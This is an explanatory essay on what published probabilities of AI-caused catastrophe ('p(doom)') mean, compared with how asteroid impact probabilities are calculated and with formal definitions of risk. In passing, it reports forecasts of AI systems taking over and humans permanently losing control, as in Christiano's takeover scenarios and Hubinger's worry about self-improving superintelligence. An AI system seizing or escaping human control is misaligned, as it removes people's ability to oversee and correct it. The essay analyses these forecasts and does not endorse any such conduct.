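# Estimating the probability of serious harm from AI, and how far the estimates can be trusted

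## What a stated probability of harm from AI means

Researchers, company executives and forecasters have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause serious harm, such as human extinction. People in the field call such an estimate p(doom), which Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The name may go back to a Boston programmer in 2009, according to L'Express. The estimates span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put his at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates differ partly because people disagree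 about AI and partly because they attach their numbers to different events, periods and conditions.

These numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). A day later the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, about that figure. Hinton called 10% not unreasonable and 1%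 "very foolish", but also said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*).

To interpret Hubinger's figure, a reader has to establish which event it covers, by when, under what conditions, and whose probability it is, even though it looks like a failure rate for a machine part.

### The event

The event in Hubinger's post is clearly defined as the death of all humans, though he did not spell out how that would come about, as MyJoyOnline noted. Others described vaguer or wider events. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing highly capable systems, wrote of "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a figure that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set beside the extinction estimates. Hinton's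 range of 10–20% referred to catastrophic harm when he spoke to NDTV, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) treated several such figures as "different numbers on the same claim", although they refer to different events.

People often use "doom" for three different events: extinction, permanent disempowerment, and the death of more than 10% of the people alive within five years, which is the usual meaning of a global catastrophe. Extinction is the narrowest and always ends humanity's control over its future, so an existential catastrophe must be at least as probable as extinction. A rapid extinction is also a global catastrophe. But a pandemic engineered with AI's help could kill 15% of humanity and leave survivors who rebuild,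 while AI systems could take lasting control of governments and industry without killing anyone. A single probability could fit all three events only if mass death and loss of control always meant extinction.

One person's beliefs can produce several different figures for p(doom), as estimates published by Paul Christiano show. Christiano is a former head of alignment at the AI company OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lists his estimates as 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The probability that both happen is 11%, half of the takeover probability. In the other half of the takeover cases, most people survive those ten years, and the remaining 9 percentage points of mass death come from causes such as war or terrorism.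 Someone with these beliefs could report a p(doom) of 11% (a takeover that kills most people), 20%, 22%, or 31% (either event). None of these is a probability of extinction, because the estimates for most humans dying include cases in which some survive.

The meaning of an estimate also depends on whether it describes what AI "could" do or what it will do. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reported Hubinger's post as giving a greater than 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans, and NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that the BBC presenter used the same wording in her question to Hinton. Read strictly, that is the chance that a system able to kill everyone will exist. The chance that such a system does kill everyone can only be equal or lower. Most readers took the number as the chance that AI will kill everyone, which is probably what Hubinger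 meant.

### The period

Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" comes by the end of 2030. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* used both time frames, with "this decade" in the summary above the article and "the next decade" in the text below it.

If the probability of the event in any one year is a constant *h*, the newspaper's summary more than doubles the claim in its text. The chance of getting through ten years without the event is (1 − *h*)^10. Setting that to 0.9, to match the text's 10% over ten years, gives *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. At that rate the probability is about 4.4% by the end of 2030, 19% over twenty years and 65% over a century. To reach 10% by the end of 2030, as in the summary, the yearly rate would have to be about 2.4%, which gives 22% over the full ten years.

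A constant rate makes conversion easy, but it does not match the worry Hubinger described. In a follow-up, he said that today's chatbots pose a low risk of extinction and that his concern was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On that view, the yearly probability starts near zero and climbs. For example, five years at zero followed by five years at 2.1% a year also gives 10% over the decade.

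Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, spoke of a "0 per cent chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, as The Business Times reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end* (2026). A forecaster could accept something very close to Huang's figure for 2030 and Hubinger's for 2036 without contradiction, because the two figures cover different periods. The two men do disagree, since Huang denies that AI threatens humanity with extinction at all, but their numbers alone do not show that.

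A person's opinion can also change while their stated percentage stays the same. Hinton used to think of a window of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now 10 or less, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). Someone who keeps the figure at 10% while the window shrinks from 30 years to 10 has tripled the yearly probability, from about 0.35% to 1.05%.

The same arithmetic applies to the number of times people use a system. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, examine what "probability" could mean in the European Union's AI law, which sets stricter duties for systems that pose more serious risks. They point out that the chance of harm from a given interaction with an AI system is usually low, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during a year is much higher, because it accumulates over users and over time.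 Suppose that each interaction has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a certain harm, and that people have a billion independent interactions with the system in a year. The probability of at least one such harm in the year is

1 − (1 − 10^−9)^(10^9) ≈ 1 − e^−1 ≈ 63%.

The probability of harm would be 9.5% over a hundred million interactions and above 99.99% over ten billion. "One in a billion" per interaction and "63%" over a billion interactions describe the same system. Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies could engage in "risk hacking", which includes picking whichever figure suits them.

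Independence is a strong assumption, since every copy of a model shares the same flaws. If the harmful interactions came in batches of a thousand at the same average rate, the expected number would still be one a year, but the chance of any harm in a given year would fall to about 0.1%. The conversion suits harms that can recur, such as dangerous medical advice, but not extinction, which can happen only once and for which nobody has a rate per interaction.

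### The condition

Hubinger's post, as the press quoted it, states no condition. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added one, reporting a 10% chance "without proper safeguards". This is a different forecast, because it covers only futures in which proper safeguards are missing. An unconditional forecast averages over every future the forecaster thinks possible, including those in which companies slow down, governments step in, or superintelligence never arrives.

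Christiano's statement of September 2026 is conditional. He wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently. This puts a high probability on losing control if the condition is met, but leaves open how likely the condition is. He separately described a meaningful chance of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), but gave no number for it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-certainty is also conditional. He thinks everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

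Two people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can state the same probability of catastrophe because they also disagree about how fast it will progress. One might think superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving within the decade and an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The other might think it has an 80% chance of arriving in that time and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If neither sees any other route to catastrophe, both put the probability at 4%. A reader who sees only that figure can't tell whether the person giving it expects superintelligence soon, or how dangerous they think it would be.

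Assumptions about protective action matter just as much. Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if nobody takes serious precautions and 2% if companies and governments do, and thinks it 70% likely that they will. The overall probability is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 2%, or 10.4%. The forecaster could truthfully say 30%, 10% or 2%, depending on what the estimate assumes about precautions. If a politician heard the 10%, judged it tolerable and cancelled the precautions, the forecaster's estimate would rise to 30%.

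The optimists whose case the Los Angeles Times summarised point out that the Y2K computer bug and other predicted disasters mostly did not happen, because people, governments and companies fixed the problems. This supports a low overall probability of harm, but not a low probability if nobody fixes anything. A warning that prompted repairs was not wrong just because the disaster did not happen. Some forecasts state their assumption. A survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Scribner charts, asked experts about 2025 to 2030 "under the current business path".

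### Frequency and degree of belief

The 10% is Hubinger's personal figure, as Financial Express pointed out, and Anthropic has not adopted it as an official estimate. L'Express credited the figure to Coxon. The word "probability" has two standard meanings, and a person's probability means something different under each.

On the first reading, a probability is a long-run frequency, meaning the share of cases in which an event happens when the same situation recurs many times. A fair die rolled many times lands on six about a sixth of the time. A 40% chance of rain can mean that it rained on about 40% of comparable days in the records. Gasiola and colleagues note that a listener might instead take the forecast to mean rain for 40% of the day or over 40% of the area, and in either case some rain is almost certain.

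On the second reading, a probability is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects something given what they know. For example, someone who gives an event a probability of 10% should regard $10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Such beliefs still have to obey the rules of probability. A person who gives extinction 10% and existential catastrophe 5% has made a mistake, whatever the facts about AI, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe.

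The decade from 2026 to 2036 will happen only once, and there is no series of comparable decades in which to count extinctions. Gasiola and colleagues describe a frequentist who assigns probability zero to anything absent from the data, and a Bayesian who starts from a prior (a probability held before the data come in) and so can reach a figure above zero for something that has never occurred. Assigning zero is hard to defend for a new technology, and it would reward a company for collecting little data. A more careful frequentist would not give a one-off event any probability at all. Hubinger's number therefore makes sense only as a degree of belief.

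Huang attacked Hinton's figure on this ground. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton largely concedes the point. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports that he told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess from gut feeling, and told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything but trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. But Huang's 0% is also a degree of belief, and a far bolder one. No later evidence could change it if he means it literally, because Bayesian updating multiplies the prior, so a prior of zero always stays at zero.

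### Chance and ignorance

A degree of belief can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, as in rolling a die whose faces everyone has seen. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as in not knowing what is printed on the die.

A fair ten-sided die with a skull on one face has a 10% probability of landing on the skull, and that probability is still 10% after a thousand rolls. If someone instead draws a die without looking from a bag of ten, nine with no skulls and one with a skull on every face, the probability of a skull on the first roll is also 10%. But that roll shows which kind of die it is, so the probability on every later roll is either zero or 100%.

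Two people who both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% can differ in the same way. One thinks the outcome depends on luck, such as which company gets there first or when an accident happens. The other thinks it depends on a fixed fact, whether present training methods yield a superintelligence that people can control, and gives a 10% chance that they don't. If superintelligence arrived and ten years passed safely, the second person would lower the estimate to nearly zero, while the first might keep it at 10% for the next decade. The constant yearly rate used above fits only the first person's view.

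Most of the uncertainty behind the September figures appears to be epistemic. Inside an AI company, Axios observed, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Gasiola and colleagues trace epistemic uncertainty to the difficulty of measurement, which is worst for events that are rare or have never happened, and they report no agreement on how to work it into a probability. (A cautious assessor might use the top of a range instead of a single figure.)

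Hinton says that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, yet he calls 1% foolish, which seems inconsistent. A defender would reply that 1% amounts to 99% confidence that all will be well, and that nobody knows enough to be so confident about beings that may soon be smarter than people. This argument has some force against very low estimates. But if it rests only on ignorance, it is too broad, because it would also raise the probability of any other unprecedented disaster someone could describe. Ignorance also gives a forecaster no reason to choose 10% over 3% or 30%, since that choice requires evidence about AI.

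## How the chance of an asteroid impact is calculated

Astronomers estimating the probability of an asteroid impact have evidence that favours one number over another. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives a 3.1% probability, as of 18 February 2025, that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Anyone with the same telescope data and suitable software could have checked that figure.

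Astronomers calculate the probability that a known asteroid will hit Earth on a particular date. They separately calculate the average number of impacts per year from all asteroids whose orbits come near Earth's, including those nobody has found.

### One known asteroid

Astronomers measure the asteroid's position against the background stars on many nights and look for the orbit that best fits the measurements. They usually use least squares, which finds the orbit with the smallest sum of squared differences between predicted and measured positions. Because every measurement contains some error, slightly different orbits fit almost as well. A computer follows these orbits forward under gravity to the date of the encounter, which gives a region of possible positions for the asteroid. The probability of impact is the share of that region that Earth covers, with likelier positions counting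 for more.

The simplest way to estimate that share is by sampling. *NEOForCE* (2025), which presents a new system for predicting impacts, describes drawing a large number of "virtual asteroids" from the range of possible orbits, following each one, and dividing the number that collide by the total. In *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026), 426 of 10,000 sampled orbits hit the Moon, which gives a probability of 4.26%. A separate run in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) produced 410 hits and a probability of 4.1 ± 0.2%. The difference between the two results is small enough to be explained by random sampling.

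Sampling cannot detect a probability much smaller than one divided by the number of samples. For another asteroid, 2009 FD, *Non-gravitational Perturbations and Virtual Impactors* (2014) used a million samples to detect probabilities of about one in a million. *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment* (Roa, Farnocchia and Chesley, 2021) introduced Sentry-II, a NASA system that searches directly for orbits that end in a collision. It finds 99% of possible impacts at a probability of about 3 in 10 million. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the NEODyS service run their own systems, so astronomers can compare the results.

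### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. The probability that it would hit Earth rose steadily and passed 1% on 27 January (Farnocchia, 2025, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*). That took the asteroid to level 3 on the Torino scale, which rates impact hazard from 0 to 10. It also led the International Asteroid Warning Network to issue its first threat notice (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*). NASA's published figures then changed as follows.

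| Date | Probability of hitting Earth | Probability of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2025 | 2.3% | – |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | – |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1% |
| Late February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| June 2025 | – | 4.3% |
| March 2026 | none in the next 100 years | none in 2032 |

ESA's estimate peaked at 2.8% on 18 February and halved the next day after observations with the Very Large Telescope, according to YubaNet's copy of the agency's statement.

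A simplified example shows how the probability of impact could triple and then fall to zero. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions form a line 100 Earth widths long (about 1.3 million km), all equally likely, and Earth lies somewhere on that line. The probability of impact is then 1 in 100, or 1%. New observations shorten the line to 32 widths. Earth is still on it, so the probability rises to 1 in 32, or 3.1%. Further observations shorten the line to 20 widths, and Earth now lies beyond its end, so the probability falls to zero. The probability changed because astronomers learned more about the asteroid's path, which stayed the same throughout.

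The rise to 3.1% gave no reason to expect a further rise on average. Suppose 100 asteroids each have a 1-in-100 chance of hitting Earth. When astronomers shorten each asteroid's line of possible positions from 100 Earth widths to 32, Earth drops off the line for about 68 asteroids and stays on it for about 32. Those 32 now have a 1-in-32 chance each, so on average one of them will hit, as the original 1% implied. If the lines shorten in smaller steps, say from 100 widths to 90, most of the asteroids show a small rise before they drop out. Discover Magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032* reports that Bruce Betts, chief scientist of the Planetary Society, calls it common for the odds to go up before they fall to zero.

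Astronomers can also check these probabilities against how often asteroids hit Earth. Asteroids of this size hit about once in 5,000 years, so Farnocchia described a 1% impact probability as a one-in-50-year event. If the 1% figures are right, one warning in a hundred ends in an impact. There should therefore be about 100 warnings in 5,000 years, or one every 50 years, assuming that telescopes catch every asteroid that is going to hit. If 1% warnings came every year and nothing ever hit, astronomers would know that their probabilities were too high.

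### The chance of hitting the Moon

Astronomers took longer to rule out a lunar impact because the asteroid faded from view in spring 2025. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures needed to reproduce the probability of that impact. Astronomers knew the plane of the orbit well, but not how far along the orbit the asteroid would be, so the possible positions formed a long, thin line. The paper describes the position on that line with one coordinate, estimated from the 2025 data as −269,000 km with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon if the true value lay between −260,500 and −257,870 km.

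Those limits are 8,500 and 11,130 km from the central estimate, or 0.37 and 0.48 standard deviations. The share of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution between them is

Φ(0.484) − Φ(0.370) ≈ 0.686 − 0.644 = 0.042,

where Φ(*z*) is the share of the distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its centre. The result is 4.2%, close to NASA's 4.3%.

In February 2026 the team observed the asteroid with the James Webb Space Telescope. The new estimate of its position was −280,610 km, with a standard deviation of 720 km. The nearest position that would lead to a lunar impact was about 20,100 km from this estimate, or 28 standard deviations, which rules out an impact. De Wit and colleagues expect the asteroid to pass 22,900 ± 800 km from the Moon's centre. They also ruled out an Earth impact in 2047, which had been possible under earlier estimates. NASA (2026) stressed that the update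 reflected better knowledge of the asteroid's position, not a change in its path.

The earlier estimate of 4.3% was still sound. The new position lay half a standard deviation from the old prediction, so the stated uncertainty had been about right. A search of telescope images from 2016, reported in *2024 YR4* (2026), left two likely ranges for the asteroid's closest distance to the Moon, 20,000–28,000 km and 51,000–57,000 km. The Webb result falls in the nearer range.

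### All asteroids, including those nobody has found

Most near-Earth asteroids above 140 metres across don't threaten Earth on any known date, and many haven't been discovered yet. Astronomers estimate how often asteroids this large hit Earth by multiplying how many there are by the average impact rate per asteroid.

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, worked through this with six undergraduates. Surveys had found 10,502 objects of at least that size by mid-2023. Estimates of the share found ranged from 38% to 55%, with an average of 46%, so the total was about 10,502 / 0.46, or 22,800. For the rate, the students simulated 5 million objects over 150 years, and three hit Earth. That gives 3 / (5,000,000 × 150), or 4 impacts per billion objects per year. The product is

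22,800 × 4 × 10^−9 ≈ 9.1 × 10^−5 impacts a year,

or one impact every 11,000 years. Three hits are a small sample. Had there been two or four, the interval would have been about 17,000 or 8,000 years.

*NEOMOD 3* (2024) estimates the interval at 19,000–24,000 years. At that rate, the students' simulation would produce about 1.8 hits on average, and three or more about a quarter of the time by chance. The two results are therefore compatible, even though they differ by about a factor of two.

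The table below uses the estimates in *NEOMOD 3* for objects up to 5 km. Its last column assumes a constant impact rate. The 10 km estimate extends the trend among large objects, whose number falls roughly as diameter to the power −2.6, so doubling the diameter divides the number by 2^2.6, or about 6. The numbers of objects above 5 and 10 km are calculated by dividing the impact rate by the impact rate per object.

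| Diameter above | Number of near-Earth objects | Average interval between impacts | Probability of at least one impact in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6.5 million | about 40 years | about 90% |
| 30 m | 310,000–430,000 | 900–1,200 years | about 10% |
| 100 m | 27,000–33,000 | 12,000–15,000 years | 0.7% |
| 140 m | 18,000–22,000 | 19,000–24,000 years | 0.5% |
| 300 m | 6,600–8,200 | 55,000–69,000 years | 0.16% |
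| 1 km | 770–890 | 570,000–660,000 years | 0.016% |
| 5 km | about 20 | about 33 million years | 0.0003% |
| 10 km | about 3 | about 200 million years | 0.00005% |

Independent records support some of these figures better than others. *The steady state population of Earth's minimoons of lunar provenance* (2025) compares telescope-based estimates of how often asteroids hit Earth with the impact rate implied by craters on the Moon. For objects of at least 1 km, the rate for Earth is about 11.8 times the rate for the Moon. Earth is a target about 13.4 times as large, so the two records agree within the uncertainty in the crater counts.

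The match is worse for 10-metre asteroids. In 2002, Brown and colleagues used satellite records of explosions in the atmosphere to estimate that objects of this size hit about every 10 years, uncertain by a factor of two, according to *NEOMOD 2* (2023). The model in *NEOMOD 2* gives about 17 years, and the later model behind the table gives about 40, four times the satellite figure. One possible explanation is that small asteroids are darker than the model assumes, so the model underestimates their size from their brightness. Even with known physics and a record of repeated impacts, a model can therefore be wrong by a factor of four for sizes that astronomers have not measured well.

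### What surveys changed

Surveys have not changed the estimated frequency of impacts much. For objects larger than about 140 metres, Nugent and colleagues list a 1958 estimate of 4.6 impacts per 100,000 years and two recent estimates of 4, although others have ranged from 1 to 50. They take the similarity between the early and recent estimates as a sign that undiscovered objects follow much the same kinds of orbits as known ones, with the possible exception of objects from outside the solar system.

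The danger over the next century has fallen much more. No asteroid found so far has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth, so astronomers can subtract the share they have found from the total. For objects above 140 metres, this reduces the students' 9.1 impacts per 100,000 years to between 4.1 and 5.6. The asteroids' orbits have not changed, but an estimate for the coming century can use the catalogue of known objects, whereas the long-run frequency treats every object's position as unknown. A survey could also have raised the estimate by finding an asteroid on course for Earth.

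Most of the remaining danger comes from asteroids nobody has found. The US Congress told NASA to find 90% of objects above 140 metres by 2020, but Grav, Mainzer and colleagues (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, put the share found at about 38%. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) put the share at 26–34% for objects above roughly 100 metres. Surveys have improved knowledge of kilometre-sized objects so much that attention has moved to smaller ones, as de Wit and colleagues note.

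### How AI compares

Five things make the asteroid estimates possible: known physical laws, objects that people can count, many smaller events of the same kind, new data that narrows the estimate, and a hazard that does not react to people. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no equivalent of the physical laws, and AI can react to what people do. They have the other three only in part.

Gravity determines where an asteroid goes. The largest correction de Wit and colleagues considered was the Yarkovsky effect, the slight push an asteroid gets from giving off heat, and it would have widened their uncertainty by only 5%. No comparable law lets a researcher calculate from a training method what an AI system will do once it is more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this contrast in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where they argue that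 the asteroid method does not carry over to AI.

Counting the AI systems in use and users' conversations with them helps people estimate harms that recur, but there are no superintelligent systems to count yet.

AI also has a record of smaller harms, but these are much less closely connected to an existential catastrophe than small asteroids are to large ones. A 30-metre asteroid and a 1-kilometre asteroid both hit Earth because their orbits cross its path at the wrong moment, and astronomers have measured how the number of asteroids falls as size increases. A chatbot's bad medical advice and an AI takeover could have entirely different causes, so a falling rate of bad advice might be only weak evidence about the chance of a takeover.

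Asteroid estimates converge quickly as new data arrives. NASA's and ESA's estimates differed by 0.3 percentage points at their peak, and both agencies halved them a day later. Astronomers also knew where 2024 YR4 would appear in the Webb images if it were on course for the Moon, and NASA found it about 22 pixels from there. Forecasters can also revise their estimates in response to tests of AI models, but they have no agreed way to calculate a probability of extinction from a test result. Developers also keep changing the AI systems, while the asteroid's orbit stayed the same.

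Astronomers leave any deflection out of an asteroid's impact probability, so the figure is the chance of impact if nobody intervenes. People can intervene, as NASA's DART spacecraft showed when it hit a small asteroid moon and changed its orbital period by 33 minutes. A forecaster of AI catastrophe can also state which precautions an estimate assumes, though an overall estimate still depends on how people respond. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay therefore went too far in concluding that a probabilistic approach to AI catastrophe is useless. The reader argued that AI has no baseline without intervention, because there would be no AI without human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

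The comparison still helps us interpret AI estimates. The estimated probability of an asteroid impact can triple and then fall to zero without anyone making a mistake, so a safe decade would not prove that Hubinger's 10% was unreasonable. A low probability can also justify collecting more data. Astronomers asked for time on the Webb telescope when the chance of an asteroid hitting the Moon was 4%.

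An object about 10 km across probably killed the dinosaurs. In the asteroid table, the probability of another that size hitting Earth in a given century is about 1 in 2 million. Even a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century would be about 2,000 times as high. But the asteroid figure is based on counted objects and measured orbits, while the 0.1% would be somebody's judgement, so the ratio is no more reliable than that judgement.

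## How severity differs from probability

Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, measured in deaths, money or lasting damage. Risk combines the possible harms with the probability and severity of each. For example, asteroids 10 metres across hit Earth far more often than asteroids 10 km across, but they rarely do any damage, while a single 10 km asteroid could end civilisation. Ranking the two by probability alone would put the smaller ones first.

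### What can happen, how likely and how bad

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each scenario gets one line with a description *s*, a probability *p* and a consequence *x*. The risk is the complete list,

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}.

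The nuclear industry and its US regulator both use this definition, according to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014).

Paul Christiano's estimates for the ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete fit this form.

| What happens | Probability | Most people die? | People lose control to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover that kills most people | 11% | yes | yes |
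| AI takeover that most people survive | 11% | no | yes |
| Mass death without a takeover | 9% | yes | no |
| Neither | 69% | no | no |

The last two columns describe different kinds of damage. Kaplan and Garrick allow for this by letting *x* stand for several quantities at once. In a study of trains carrying spent nuclear fuel, for example, they tabulate the probability that at least a given number of people receive at least a given dose of radiation.

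No list of possible scenarios is ever complete. Critics of an early reactor safety study distrusted it because it left out accidents its authors hadn't thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept the point and add an "other" category to the list, which also needs a probability. They also reply that the alternatives to building reactors have unforeseen consequences too, so the objection doesn't favour either choice. For AI, the probability of "other" scenarios could be large, since nobody has seen a system far more capable than people.

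The EU's AI Act defines risk more briefly, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm" and "the severity of ...". The EU's 2023 regulation on product safety uses nearly the same words, as the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* shows. Neither definition includes a method for combining the two. Combining them is harder for risks to fundamental rights, which the Act also covers. KASTEL's *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* describes these risks as bringing in a qualitative perspective. Analysts can count deaths, but they have no agreed unit for unfair treatment by a hiring system.

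Paté-Cornell (2025) notes that some people also use "risk" to mean only the probability of failure. The word has that meaning in "a 10% risk of extinction".

### Expected loss

Analysts usually combine probability and severity by multiplying them. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives the expected loss from one scenario as *p* × *d*, where *p* is the probability and *d* is the damage. With several scenarios, the analyst adds the products. The result is the average loss over many repetitions.

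Suppose that one hazard has an 80% chance of killing 100 people this year, and another has a 1-in-100-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected losses are

0.8 × 100 = 80 deaths

10^−8 × (8 × 10^9) = 80 deaths.

The two hazards have the same expected loss, but a government would prepare for them very differently. It should expect to need hospital beds for the first. Extra beds would not help with the second, which will almost certainly kill nobody but would leave no hospitals if it did happen.

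The first estimate is also easier to check. Over 50 years, the first hazard would cause about 40 disasters and 4,000 deaths, so a wrong probability would soon show up in the records. The second hazard has the same expected toll over 50 years, but the chance of seeing even one death from it is about 1 in 2 million. If an analyst had put its probability ten times too low, the true expected loss would be 800 deaths a year, and the analyst could not discover the error from experience. The expected loss from the first hazard could not exceed 100 deaths a year, however wrong the estimate, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

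For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick say it is misleading to define risk as "probability times consequence". They prefer "probability and consequence", which keeps the two numbers separate.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers multiplied in this way when he explained why he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, he writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. World population is a little over 8 billion, so the sum is

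0.001 × 8.2 billion ≈ 8.2 million.

In this calculation, "0.1%" means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If the mathematicians instead reduced a 10% probability by a thousandth of its value, it would fall by 0.01 points and they would save about 820,000 expected lives. The calculation also assumes that the people saved would not die in another catastrophe soon afterwards, that every life counts equally, and that people not yet born don't count at all. With a 0.1-point reduction, the work would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone and would otherwise make no difference to whether humanity survived.

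The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.1-point reduction is hypothetical. Nobody can measure so small a change in a probability on which informed people disagree so widely. The work might also raise the probability, for instance by helping companies build more capable systems. If it were equally likely to raise or lower the probability by 0.1 points, the expected number of lives saved would be zero. Gowers's calculation shows that a tiny reduction would be worth a great deal, which is a good reason to look for one, but it does not show that mathematicians can achieve it.

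### Exceedance curves and heavy tails

An exceedance curve shows more than an expected loss does, because it gives the probability that harm reaches or passes each level of severity. To draw one, Kaplan and Garrick sort the scenarios from mildest to worst and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst. For the hazard that might kill 100 people, the curve is flat at 80% up to 100 deaths and then drops to zero. For the hazard that might kill everyone, it is flat at 1 in 100 million up to 8 billion deaths.

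The asteroid frequencies given earlier form an exceedance curve, since each one counts all objects above a certain size. The table below replaces size with impact energy, which is closer to a measure of harm. It assumes the asteroids are rock with a density of 2,600 kg per cubic metre and travel at 17 km a second. Energy grows with the cube of the diameter, so an asteroid ten times as wide hits with a thousand times the energy.

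| Diameter above | Energy above (megatons of TNT) | Probability of at least one impact in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.05 | about 90% |
| 30 m | 1.3 | about 10% |
| 100 m | 47 | 0.7% |
| 1 km | 47,000 | 0.016% |
| 5 km | 6 million | 0.0003% |
| 10 km | 47 million | 0.00005% |

The number of people an asteroid kills depends on where it hits as well as on its energy. The same asteroid could kill millions over a city and nobody over an empty ocean. For an exercise with an invented asteroid, NASA (2026) therefore modelled the blast, heat and tsunami from many possible impacts and calculated how many people each would affect. This produced a range of possible numbers of people affected, with a probability for each.

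The table also shows how rare events can dominate an average. Multiplying each energy by how often impacts of at least that energy occur gives about 0.35 megatons per century for the 100-metre row, 8 for the 1-km row and 24 for the 10-km row. Impacts by objects larger than 10 km are over 300 times as rare as those by objects larger than 1 km, but each releases at least 1,000 times as much energy as a 1-km impact. A distribution with this shape has a heavy tail. If the probability of exceeding a given severity falls less than tenfold each time that severity rises tenfold, the largest events contribute the most to the expected loss.

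Nobody knows whether harm from AI has a heavy tail, but invented figures show what would follow if it did.

| Deaths | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 8 billion | 0.01% | 800,000 |

The expected loss is 811,100 deaths. Almost 99% of it comes from extinction, which is the least likely outcome and the one whose probability is supported by the least evidence. Lowering that probability from 0.01% to 0.001% would reduce the total to 91,100, while doubling the probability of the 1,000-death accident would add only 100.

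This is a reason both to study extreme outcomes and to distrust any single figure for expected loss. Leaving out the last row because its probability is too uncertain has the same effect as setting that probability to zero, and reduces the expected loss to 11,100.

### The Torino and Palermo scales

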